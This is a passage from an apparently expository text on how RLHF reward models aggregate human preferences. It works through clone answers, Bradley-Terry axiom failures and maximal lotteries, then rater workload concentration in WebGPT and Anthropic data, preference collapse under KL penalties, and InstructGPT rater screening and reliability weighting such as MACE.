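It is weaker evidence about how often this happens, because Procaccia and colleagues chose the topics and the raters' tastes to expose the problem. They say answers to a plain "Describe Paris" prompt might be more balanced. They also used a single AI model to simulate all the raters. The effect of clones in a real dataset depends on how unevenly its answers cover the possibilities and how much its raters disagree.

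To fix this, they give each answer a weight $w$ and multiply each comparison's term in the loss by $w(a)\,w(b)$. An answer's weight is the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data, so two near-copies split the weight that one would have had alone. With this change, adding restaurants hardly affected the average reward of any topic.

Someone still has to define the set of possible answers and the distance between them, which is another way to influence the result. The method also helps only when raters are almost indifferent between the copies. Suppose red and green were similar enough to get a quarter of the weight each, leaving half for blue. Red would still come first in the five-rater example, because all five raters prefer it to green.

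Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a maximal lottery, which assigns each answer a probability such that no other lottery would beat it in a majority vote on average. They prove that an existing training method, Nash learning from human feedback, approximates this rule. In the five-rater example, the lottery always picks blue, whether or not green is an option.

The Paris raters have no such winner, because romance beats art, art beats food and food beats romance. The lottery would pick romance 40% of the time, food 40% and art 20%. Adding an exact copy of food would split food's 40% between the two copies and leave the other chances unchanged. This keeps the choice of answers from skewing the result, but if a majority of raters share a favorite, the lottery always picks it.

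### When scores must follow features

If the model can give each answer any score, it scores $a$ above $b$ whenever every rater ranks $a$ above $b$. For each rater, $a$ beats $b$ and every answer that $b$ beats, so $a$ collects more wins. As noted earlier, this can fail when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested such rewards against two axioms, which in social choice theory are basic requirements on a voting rule. The first is unanimity, also called Pareto optimality. The second, pairwise majority consistency, requires the fitted scores to match the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists and the features can produce it. Bradley-Terry fitting fails both, even when every rater ranks every answer.

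The proof uses three answers and a near-copy of each. For example, let the two features be length and number of sources, both measured relative to answer $c$. Two thirds of raters value length and sources equally. The other third want short answers and don't care about sources. The table leaves out the near-copies of $a$ and $b$, which are slightly shorter than the originals.

| Answer | Length | Sources | Value to two thirds of raters | Value to one third | Fitted score |
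|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| $b$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| $c$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $c'$ | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | just below 0 |

Every rater prefers $c'$ to $c$, but $c'$ gets the lower score. Most raters like its extra sources, and the rest like that it is shorter.

This happens because the comparisons among $a$, $b$ and $c$ dominate the loss. In each of those pairs, two thirds of raters prefer the longer answer, so the best fit spaces the three scores evenly. A weight of 0.47 on length is enough to produce this spacing, and any substantial weight on sources would make it uneven. The fitted model therefore scores answers almost entirely by length, which puts the shorter $c'$ below $c$. The raters' unanimous preference between $c'$ and $c$ has little effect on the fit because the two answers are so similar.

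For the same reason, the reversal does little harm here. The two scores differ by about 0.005, so even at $\beta = 10$ the odds between the answers shift by only about 5%. Unanimity is also rare among large numbers of raters.

A more flexible reward function doesn't necessarily preserve unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and a limit on the size of their parameters. They conjecture that the same holds for transformers, the networks behind today's language models.

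Their counterexamples become more elaborate as the reward function becomes more flexible. For polynomials of degree $d$, the proof places $d(d+1)+2$ answers at carefully chosen positions, so degree 10 requires 112 answers. That makes it hard to say whether such failures would occur in ordinary data.

Hollender and Kraiczy then tried to solve the problem by choosing the comparisons differently. Each comparison corresponds to an arrow in feature space, from one answer to the other. Long arrows and common directions have the most influence on the fit. In the example, the arrow from $c$ to $c'$ is about 50 times shorter than the one from $b$ to $a$. If the arrows all have the same length and cover every direction evenly, a linear reward always respects unanimity, as long as at least two raters differ. Rescaling can equalize the lengths, but covering all directions may require reweighting the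 data or collecting more. Even then, the fit can go against a consistent set of majorities.

In some datasets, no linear reward could satisfy both axioms. If three answers have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can rank them only in ascending or descending order, and four of the six possible rankings are out of reach. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measure how far a dataset is from allowing a solution. They let each answer's score deviate from the linear formula and calculate the smallest total deviation that satisfies the axioms. (They also report a wrong value in the proof by Ge and colleagues, which can be corrected without changing the theorem.)

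Those deviations exist only for answers already in the data, so they can't be used to score new ones. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore developed a second method that also penalizes the linear part for each pair it gets wrong. On a dataset of judgments about deliberation, this method's linear reward violated the axioms 16.12% less often than one fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss, so most of the violations remained.

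Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One part comes from features too coarse to distinguish between answers, and it shrinks as the features become richer. The other comes from majority cycles like the one among the Paris topics, which no set of scores can fit, and richer features expose more of them. In experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the total loss was often lowest when the features had an intermediate level of detail.

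### Can majority labels fix the fit?

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* why RLHF works so well in practice if it fails such basic requirements. They answer that developers usually pay for only one label per comparison.

Suppose every pair of answers has exactly one label. Each share $p(a,b)$ is then either 0 or 1, and an answer's Borda count is the number of rivals it beat. An answer that beat all the others has $m-1$ wins, which no rival can match, so it gets the highest score. If the labels form a consistent ranking, the fit reproduces that ranking.

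A developer with several raters per pair can get the same result by taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting. The fitted scores then rank answers by the number of majority votes they win, as in the Copeland rule. In the five-rater example, blue wins two majority votes, red one and green none, so blue comes first, as it did without green.

The mathematics is sound, but with one label per pair the "majority" is a single person. Imagine a large pool in which 40% of raters rank the colors red, green, blue and 60% rank them blue, red, green. The developer draws raters at random, separately for each pair, and records the majority's choice. The possible results of the fit are:

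| Raters per pair | Blue comes first | Red comes first | All three tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 40% | 24% |
| 3 | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| 7 | 50% | 29% | 21% |

With one rater per pair, red is still more likely than blue to come first. The theorem holds in all of these draws because the fit always agrees with the recorded labels, but it doesn't guarantee that those labels agree with most raters. Ensuring that agreement takes many raters per pair, and Xiao and colleagues cite cost as the reason developers use only one.

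The odds change if one person judges all the pairs for a prompt. In an OpenAI project that Xiao and colleagues cite, each rater ranked between four and nine answers at a time. If a rater's ranking is consistent, the fit reproduces it exactly. This amounts to a random dictatorship for each prompt, so blue would come first 60% of the time.

Both calculations treat each prompt separately, but a real reward model is trained on many prompts at once. If similar choices recur, each judged by a different rater, the model averages over their labels. The shares are then no longer 0 or 1, and the model's ranking again follows the Borda count. This happened in the Paris experiment, where every comparison had a single label and adding restaurants still changed the winner.

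Xiao and colleagues also assume that the model can score answers freely. When rewards are a weighted sum of features, Ge and colleagues proved that fitting to majority labels restores pairwise majority consistency. But no linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can guarantee unanimity, because such a rule treats a five-to-zero vote the same as a three-to-two vote.

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top down, each time choosing the answer with the most majority wins among those that a linear reward could place there. It also never ranks an answer above one that every rater prefers to it. To use the rule, a developer must know which pairs are unanimous, and with few labels per pair can only estimate this.

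Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental" and don't present single labels as a deliberate safeguard. They recommend voting on each pair before fitting if developers start to collect more labels. Voting would stop green from determining whether red or blue ranks higher, but it would also let any 51 of 100 raters decide every pair they agree about, as long as the majorities don't form a cycle.

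They see the unfairness in this too. They suggest that if three of five raters prefer one answer, the system should give it 60% of the time and the other answer 40%, as in the Malaysian example at $\beta = 1$.

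## Label volume: five contractors who supplied half of WebGPT's data

OpenAI's WebGPT was a version of the language model GPT-3 that searched the web and answered questions with references. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) reports that 56 contractors supplied the human data and that the top five provided around half of it. With equal workloads, five contractors would have supplied about 9%.

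WebGPT's contractors gave 6,209 demonstrations, in which they used a browser to answer a question themselves, and 21,548 comparisons between AI answers. Only the comparisons train the reward model. If OpenAI counted each demonstration and comparison as one item when calculating that half, the five contractors supplied between 36% of the comparisons (if they did all the demonstrations) and 64% (if they did none).

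A common way to summarize such a distribution is the effective number of raters. If rater $i$ supplied a share $s_i$ of the labels, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

With equal workloads this is just the number of raters, and it falls as the work becomes more concentrated. For WebGPT, the most even split that fits the record gives each of the top five 10% and each of the other 51 just under 1%. The squares then add up to 0.055, so the effective number is at most about 18. If the top five instead supplied 20%, 12%, 8%, 6% and 4%, it is at most 14. (Kohli's formula for AI judges measured something else, the overlap between their errors. A group of raters can have both problems.)

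The effective number of raters limits how well the labels can represent a wider population. Suppose 60% of people always prefer long answers, 40% always prefer short ones, and OpenAI hires contractors at random. The share of labels favoring long answers will typically differ from 60% by about $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / n_{\text{eff}}}$, which is 11 percentage points with 18 effective raters and 7 points with 56. OpenAI trained its final reward models on around 16,000 comparisons. If each had come from a different person, the typical difference would be 0.4 points.

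Concentrating labels among a few contractors can also reverse a majority. Suppose the top five supply half the comparisons and all prefer long answers, while the other contractors prefer short ones by 60% to 40% and divide the remaining work evenly. Long answers then have the support of 45% of the contractors but win 70% of the labels. The five would lose only if practically everyone else opposed them, so together they come close to meeting the definition of a near-dictator. This requires the five to agree with each other, but WebGPT's contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time, so the top five probably split on many comparisons.

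### Anthropic's select workers

Anthropic also relied on a small group of workers for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). It first invited workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Roughly 20 of them produced about 80% of the data, which puts the effective number of raters at 31 or fewer, however many other people took part. Anthropic then reviewed the conversations of only these 20 and chose "select" workers from among them to keep working with.

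The company later had around 30 select workers, about half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. In a typical week the Mechanical Turk workers supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons, so on average each supplied four to six times as many as an Upwork worker. The effective number for the group was therefore at most 20 to 22.

Bai and colleagues attribute the difference partly to pay. Mechanical Turk workers earned money per task, which encouraged quick conversations, and they opted in to more work. Upwork workers earned an hourly rate. If the two groups had different tastes in AI answers, the payment scheme influenced whose tastes the reward model learned.

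According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's public dataset contains 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters but doesn't separate them by rater. Outsiders therefore can't calculate any rater's share of the labels or the effect of removing a prolific rater.

### From a share of the labels to a share of the decisions

A contractor who supplies a large share of the labels doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the reward. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a precise connection between label share and effect for rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features.

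Call a prompt with two answers a query, $z$. Write $a_z$ for the differences between the two answers' features, such as how much longer the first one is, and $\theta$ for the weights the reward model puts on the features. The score gap is then $\theta \cdot a_z$. Let $\mu_z$ be the share of the query's labels that favor the first answer. The Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over queries, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_z\big[\mu_z \log \sigma(\theta \cdot a_z) + (1-\mu_z)\log\big(1-\sigma(\theta \cdot a_z)\big)\big].$$

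Take one query and differentiate its loss with respect to the score gap. The result is $\sigma(\theta \cdot a_z) - \mu_z$, the predicted share minus the actual share. Changing the weights moves the gap in proportion to $a_z$, so the derivative with respect to $\theta$ is that difference multiplied by $a_z$. At the minimum these terms average to zero over all queries, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(\theta \cdot a_z)\, a_z\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mu_z\, a_z\big].$$

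If the fitted model chose between the answers in each pair, picking the first with the probability it predicts, the equation implies that the answers it picked would have the same average length, number of sources and so on as the answers the raters picked.

In the earlier example with length and number of sources, two thirds of the raters valued both features equally, and one third wanted short answers.

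| Pair | Difference in length | Difference in sources | Raters who chose the first answer | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ over $b$ | 1 | 0 | 66.7% | 61.5% |
| $b$ over $c$ | 1 | 1 | 66.7% | 61.5% |
| $a$ over $c$ | 2 | 1 | 66.7% | 71.8% |

All three predictions are wrong. But multiplying each share by the difference in length and adding the results gives 2.67 for both the raters and the model. The same calculation for sources gives 1.33 for both. A person whose preferences depend only on these two features, in fixed proportions, therefore benefits equally from the model's choices and the raters' choices, averaged over the three pairs.

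To see what each rater contributes, split up the share of labels:

$$\mu_z = \sum_i s_i(z)\, q_i(z),$$

where $s_i(z)$ is rater $i$'s share of the labels on query $z$ and $q_i(z)$ is the chance that this rater picks the first answer. This is also the chance that the first answer wins a lottery in which someone draws one rater, with odds proportional to the number of labels, and follows that rater's choice. On average, then, pooled training benefits or harms people exactly as much as this lottery would.

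If raters always give the same answer to the same query, and each rater's share of the labels is the same on every query, the lottery is a random dictatorship. It picks one rater with probability equal to their share, and that rater's preference decides. One of WebGPT's top five contractors would be picked about half the time, while a contractor who supplied 0.5% of the comparisons would be picked one time in 200.

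The result depends on users asking the same mix of queries that raters judged, on people's preferences following the features the reward model uses, and on those features staying fixed during training. Many reward models adjust their features as they learn, and Wojtowicz and colleagues say the guarantees then hold only approximately. A penalty on large weights also moves the model's average choices away from the raters', in proportion to the size of the penalty.

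The assumption of equal shares on every query fails in Anthropic's project. Its workers wrote their own messages to the AI system and then judged the replies. A worker who was the only one to ask about gardening supplied all the labels on gardening, however little work they did overall. Workers outside the select group mainly tried to provoke harmful replies, so they had more weight on those queries than on ordinary requests. The result still describes a lottery, but the odds differ for each kind of query.

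A developer who wants each rater to count equally can divide each comparison's term in the loss by the number of comparisons its rater supplied. Ghafouri and colleagues used the same idea to check one of their summary statistics, averaging within each rater and then across raters, and no category changed by as much as one point. In training, the correction gives more weight to any mistakes by raters who supplied few comparisons. Each comparison from a rater who supplied 20 counts a hundred times as much as one from a rater who supplied 2,000.

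### A consistent rater pulls harder

Two raters with the same label share can still have very different effects. Subtracting $\tfrac{1}{2}$ from both sides of the equation above makes rater $i$'s contribution on a query $s_i(q_i - \tfrac{1}{2})$. The term in parentheses is 0.5 for a rater who always picks the long answer and 0.1 for one who picks it 60% of the time, so the first rater has five times the effect per label.

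A rater who judges 1,000 pairs and favors the long answer 60% of the time casts 600 votes for long answers and 400 for short ones. A second rater who always prefers short answers needs only 200 comparisons to tie the totals at 600 each.

Label share overstates the influence of a prolific but careless rater. If a contractor supplied 20% of the labels by clicking at random, those labels would not favor either answer, though they would shrink the score gaps that everyone else's labels produce. A contractor who always chose the longer answer would be judging crudely but with perfect consistency, and so would influence the scores as much as a rater can.

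These weights also depend on how developers treat ties and weak preferences. WebGPT's contractors could rate two answers equally good, and OpenAI counted that as half a vote for each, which favors neither. Anthropic left out every comparison on which the worker marked the weakest available preference. This reduces the share of labels that come from workers who often chose that option and increases everyone else's.

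Raters also have a reason to exaggerate their consistency. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a rater who chooses with some randomness, and wants the fitted model to serve their own preferences, always gains by choosing more consistently than they otherwise would. They also prove that in the limit where raters are fully consistent, no rater can gain by misreporting.

### How the lottery fits with the Borda count

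This seems to conflict with the Borda result, in which the size of a rater's effect depends on how many answers they rank between two others, and raters can benefit from giving false rankings. Both results come from the same equation but describe different things.

In the example with five raters and three colors, suppose each color is a separate feature. By the equation, the fitted model then picks each color as often as the raters do in total across all the pairs. This was also the key step in deriving the Borda count. When one of the three pairs and one of the five raters are drawn at random, the rater chooses red 47% of the time, blue 40% and green 13%. The fitted model picks the colors at the same rates if it chooses according to its predicted probabilities.

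The lottery describes these totals, and the Borda result describes the order of the scores. Red gets the highest score because it has the highest total. But when only red and blue are compared, red wins 40% of the time under the lottery and 58% of the time under the fitted model. So we can use a rater's share of the tickets to predict how well that rater does on average over many queries, but not which of two particular answers the model will score higher.

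The same distinction explains the false rankings. A rater who likes blue best can help blue get the top score by falsely ranking green above red. But if the fitted model chooses between the two answers in each pair using its predicted probabilities, the false ranking only replaces some red answers with green ones, which this rater likes less.

The lottery also works only one pair at a time. If we drew a rater at random and took that person's favorite of all three colors, blue would win 60% of the time, red 40% and green never. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows that no method can implement this random dictatorship using pairwise shares alone, because different populations can produce the same shares. If half the raters rank the colors red, green, blue and the other half rank them blue, green, red, every pair splits evenly and green is nobody's favorite. If half instead rank them green, red,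 blue and the other half blue, red, green, every pair still splits evenly, so pooled training can't distinguish this population from the first, even though green is now the favorite of half the raters.

### From 51% of the labels to every decision

A lottery gives a rater who supplied 10% of the labels some influence over the result. The rater may lose that influence when the developer trains an AI system to get the highest possible score from the reward model.

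Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider two answers, one preferred by 51% of raters and the other by 49%. A reward model that fits these shares perfectly scores the first answer 0.04 points higher. A system that only maximizes its expected reward then gives the first answer every time, which Xiao, Li and colleagues call preference collapse. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the same step as multiplying all the scores by an ever larger number, which pushes every probability above one half toward 1 and every probability below it toward 0. This turns a random dictatorship into a weighted majority vote on the reward model's fitted scores.

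In practice the KL penalty holds the system back, so how much of the 49% survives depends on $\beta$, the strength of the push toward high scores. If the system started out giving both answers equally often, it ends up giving the majority's answer this often:

| Majority's share of the labels | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 10$ | $\beta = 50$ | $\beta = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
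| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically use settings equivalent to a $\beta$ between 10 and 100. At $\beta = 10$, a 51% majority gains only a modest advantage, but an 80% majority's preference prevails 99.9999% of the time.

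The result also depends on how the system answered before training. If it gave the majority's answer only 10% of the time, a 60% majority would raise that to 14% at $\beta = 1$. So even when $\beta$ preserves the raters' shares, the system reproduces them only if it gave both answers equally often before training. Xiao and colleagues stress that this bias from the starting system remains even when the reward model is perfect.

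OpenAI tried reinforcement learning for WebGPT with a penalty equivalent to $\beta = 50$ but stopped training early, so the system would have moved less than the table suggests. The best version of WebGPT instead wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. If the answers came in two otherwise identical kinds, the higher-scoring kind would win, however small its lead, unless all 64 answers were of the other kind.

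Real answers differ in many other ways, which can outweigh a small advantage. Suppose these differences make scores vary normally, with a standard deviation of about one point. A 0.04-point advantage then raises the majority kind's chance of being selected from 50% to about 53%. If WebGPT's top five contractors agreed on a preference and everyone else split evenly, that preference would win 75% of the labels. The answers it favors would then have a 1.1-point advantage, enough to be selected nearly every time.

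Some researchers have tried to preserve the raters' shares. Xiao and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety in the system's answers. In their tests, the gap between the trained system's choices and the reward model's predicted preferences shrank by 29% for one language model and 41% for another. Slocum and colleagues split the usual penalty in two, so developers can control variety separately from closeness to the starting system. In theory, one setting reproduces the raters' shares, apart from the starting system's own leaning. They got the best results with a setting between that one and ordinary training, because answer quality began to fall as variety increased.

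Slocum and colleagues suggest that noisy labels could explain part of that drop, because favoring the majority filters out some mistakes, as in Condorcet's argument for voting.

### What pooling does to 2,387 raters

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their theory on Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected at Meta. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and records which rater made each comparison. For each prompt, raters chose the best of four answers. Meta had an AI model write most of the opening answers to reflect different values, because ordinary sampling tends to produce answers too similar to reveal disagreement.

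The comparisons were spread far more evenly among raters than in the earlier projects. The median rater made 67, and the average was about 65. If a few people had done most of the work, the average would be well above the median. Raters averaged about 385 comparisons for WebGPT and 1,470 for Anthropic's public dataset.

Wojtowicz and colleagues kept the 2,387 raters with at least 20 responses. They described each answer by 15 features and estimated how much each rater valued each feature. The estimates predicted 74.5% of a rater's choices on comparisons not used in the fit. They then calculated how much each rater would benefit from different ways of combining everyone's preferences, compared with a coin toss between the two answers.

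Pooled training left some raters worse off than if the system had chosen at random. So did a random dictatorship with equal weights and a rule that maximized the average benefit, though the paper also derives rules that guarantee every rater a minimum. Having every rater label the same amount therefore doesn't protect people with unusual tastes. Even when all raters are equally likely to be drawn as dictator, a rater loses if the person drawn tends to choose against them on the queries they care about most.

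The spread between winners and losers widened when the researchers assumed that people choose more consistently. The equal-weight random dictatorship had the smallest spread when choices were highly consistent. Pooled training had the next smallest, but it was much larger, although the two methods coincide in theory when raters are fully consistent and have equal shares on every query. One possible reason is that Community Alignment's raters wrote many of their own prompts, so their shares varied from query to query.

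The random dictatorship, which gave everyone an equal chance of deciding, delivered 26.0% less total benefit than the best possible rule. On an average query, about 80% of raters preferred one answer and 20% the other, so the random dictatorship went against the majority about one time in five. If the average benefit at stake had been the same on every query, the loss would have been 40%. It was smaller because raters tended to agree more where the average benefit was larger.

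| Dataset | Average size of the majority | Benefit lost under the random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 83% | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | 80% | 26.0% |
| Charitable food distribution | 76% | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine (dilemmas about whom to save) | 71% | 41.8% |

In theory, the loss can be almost total. The proof uses a case where one person has a very strong preference and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. The lottery usually picks the majority's choice, so the majority gains a little and the other person loses a lot. Wojtowicz and colleagues say this pattern did not generally arise in their four datasets.

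These results are calculated from estimated preferences, not from raters' reactions to chatbots trained on each rule. The estimates are also much less reliable for individuals than for the whole group. To check reliability, the researchers split each rater's comparisons into two random halves. They used each half to calculate how each person's participation changed everyone else's benefit, a version of the removal effect. The correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.39 for Community Alignment, which has about 57 comparisons per rater. It was 0.90 for the kidney data, which has about 480 comparisons per person and only five features to estimate.

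## Screening and filtering raters: InstructGPT and DICES

Developers also influence whose preferences count by choosing who supplies the labels. They test candidates before hiring them, and after collecting labels they may drop or discount raters who look unreliable. Both steps often compare a rater's answers with someone else's, so a rater can fail because they were careless or because they honestly disagreed.

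### Hiring people who agree with the researchers

InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF to follow users' instructions. As Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, a company that supplies labeled data. It chose them with a four-part screening process:

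- Candidates flagged sensitive text, such as toxic, sexual or political content, and OpenAI compared their flags with its researchers' own.
- They ranked several AI answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI compared their rankings with the researchers'.
- They wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

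OpenAI looked for at least 75% agreement on the flags and on the comparisons, and a grade of at least 6 for the written answers. These cutoffs were soft. OpenAI made the final choice subjectively because it wanted a team that could recognize offense to many groups, and it could not legally hire people by their demographics.

A cutoff of 75% is demanding, since even the researchers on OpenAI's summarization project agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

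Such a test can give researchers a lot of weight even if they never label any training data. Suppose half the candidates share the researchers' preference for cautious answers and the other half prefer bold ones. The two groups prefer different answers on 40% of the test comparisons and the same answer on the other 60%. Each candidate also picks the wrong button 10% of the time. Candidates who prefer cautious answers then match the researchers on 90% of the test. Those who prefer bold answers match them on $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 58\%$, so with a 75% cutoff and a long enough test, practically all of them fail.

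Without the test, the two halves would cancel out, and cautious and bold answers would get equal scores when the choice is a matter of taste. With the test, cautious answers win 90% of the labels in those cases and score $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ points higher. The researchers provide none of the labels, but their test causes the whole gap.

The effect depends on what the test contains. If only 15% of the comparisons were matters of taste, bold candidates would match the researchers 78% of the time and pass. Three of the four parts of OpenAI's test dealt with sensitive material, where tastes probably differ more than on ordinary requests. Only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model were sensitive, so the test may have excluded people over questions they would rarely have faced on the job.

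The researchers continued to influence the raters after hiring them. They wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so a rater who followed both sets of instructions could rank the same two answers in opposite orders. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this influence and list themselves among the people whose preferences InstructGPT learned, along with the raters and the customers who wrote most of the prompts.

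Nineteen of the raters answered an anonymous survey about themselves. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and nearly 90% had a university degree. The sample is small (22% is four raters), and more than half the team didn't answer.

OpenAI also hired a separate group of raters from the same vendors without screening them, and used them only to evaluate the finished models. These unscreened raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters. So there is no sign that screening raters for agreement with the researchers made them agree more with one another, although the two groups may have judged different items.

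The unscreened raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did, which is good evidence that InstructGPT's improvement was not just a matter of the screened raters' taste. But the improvement was large, with raters preferring the biggest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, so we can learn little from this result about closer comparisons decided by taste. Ouyang and colleagues call for more work on inputs where people disagree about the right behavior.

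In another test, they split the screened raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by raters in the group left out. The reward model therefore depended only a little on which screened raters it learned from. The test included only raters who had passed the screening, so it can't show how training on the rejected candidates' choices would have changed the model.

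To save money, InstructGPT used only one rater for most comparisons, so there was usually no majority to outvote a dissenter. Screening was the main stage that could exclude dissenting views.

It is hard to tell how much developers since then have relied on similar tests. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documents for six families of AI models. OpenAI gave no further information about hiring raters for GPT-4 or its successors, and the documents for Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen contained none at all. For Llama 2, Meta tested whether candidates' judgments fit its quality criteria and its guidelines on sensitive topics, but it may have tested only the people who wrote example answers. Anthropic's 2022 project did not filter workers by agreement.

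Academic papers have similar gaps. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 labeling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. For 90.4% of the tasks, the papers reported how raters were recruited, but for just 18.7% they reported whether raters were trained. They released the guidelines given to raters for 34.1%.

### Weighting raters by reliability

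Once several raters have judged the same items, a developer can give reliable raters more weight instead of counting every vote equally. Suppose a comparison has a right answer, either A or B, and both are equally likely before anyone votes. Rater $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. A vote for A from this rater multiplies the odds that A is right by $p_i/(1-p_i)$, and a vote for B divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best rule is to add up the weights

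$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

on each side and choose the answer with the larger total. A rater who is right 50% of the time gets a weight of zero. Someone who is right only 40% of the time gets a negative weight, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B.

A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. Five of the 60% raters have a combined weight of 2.03, so the 90% rater outvotes them even when all five agree. The 90% rater has only a 54% chance of being right in that case, and a sixth 60% rater who agreed with the other five would reverse the decision.

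On this panel of six, the 90% rater is a dictator in the strict sense, because no combination of the other five votes can change the result. If there is a right answer, this works well, because the dictator is right 90% of the time, while a majority vote among the other five would be right only 68%.

But $p_i$ is usually unknown. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) traces many current methods to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene, who estimated raters' error rates and used them to estimate the true labels. A simple version starts by treating the majority's answer to each item as the truth. It then scores each rater against those answers, recalculates the answers with weights based on the scores, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

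MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), a method from 2013, adds a model of how people answer when they aren't doing the task. Rater $j$ gives the true answer with probability $\theta_j$, the rater's competence. Otherwise the rater ignores the item and picks an answer according to a personal habit $\zeta_j$, such as always clicking "safe" or choosing at random. If the true answer is $t$, the chance that the rater gives answer $a$ is

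$$P_j(a \mid t) = \theta_j\,\mathbf{1}[a=t] + (1-\theta_j)\,\zeta_j(a),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a=t]$ is 1 if $a$ is the true answer and 0 otherwise. For example, a rater with a competence of 0.8 who otherwise tosses a coin between two answers is right 90% of the time. MACE estimates competence, habits and true answers together, using nothing but the votes. Developers normally use it to weight votes, but some also use the competence scores to decide whom to exclude.

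These methods do not allow for a rater who did the task carefully and reached a different conclusion. Suppose nine raters judge the same 100 comparisons. All nine prefer the same answer on 70 of them. On the other 30, six prefer the long answer and three prefer the short one. Each rater also presses the wrong button by mistake 5% of the time. The simple method, which gives each rater one reliability score, picks the long answer for nearly all of the 30 disputed comparisons. It then scores the six at about 95% and the three at about 68%, although all nine were equally careful.

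The weights are about 2.9 for each of the six and 0.75 for each of the three, so a third of the raters hold about 11% of the total weight. This doesn't change the result when the two groups vote as blocs, since the three lose either way, but it can when the six are divided. If two of them side with the three on some item, that side has five votes out of nine and would win a simple majority vote. After weighting, it loses by about 8.1 to 11.8 because the four raters on the other side have a better record of agreeing with the majority.

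### Removing spammers from DICES and a survey

Weighting and filtering have a legitimate purpose, because some paid raters are spammers, who click through the task without doing it. To find out what filters remove in practice, Fleisig and colleagues needed datasets that still included the spammers' answers. They considered 22 datasets and found only two they could use:

| Dataset | Task | Raters | Known spammers |
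|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | Judge the safety of 350 chatbot conversations on a three-point scale | 123 | 19 |
| Survey of workers on Mechanical Turk | Answer 16 questions about their experience of online work on a seven-point scale | 207 | 40 |

Every rater answered every item. The data collectors had identified spammers using several kinds of evidence, including attention checks and manual review. Those classifications could contain mistakes, but they give a standard that doesn't rely only on how well a rater agrees with others.

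The researchers ranked raters by each of three scores, removed the lowest-scoring ones a few more at a time, and compared the results with removing raters at random. The first score was MACE's competence score. The second was a rater's average Cohen's kappa with every other rater. The third, from CrowdTruth, multiplies a rater's agreement with other individuals by their agreement with the group's combined answer, and penalizes disagreement less on ambiguous items.

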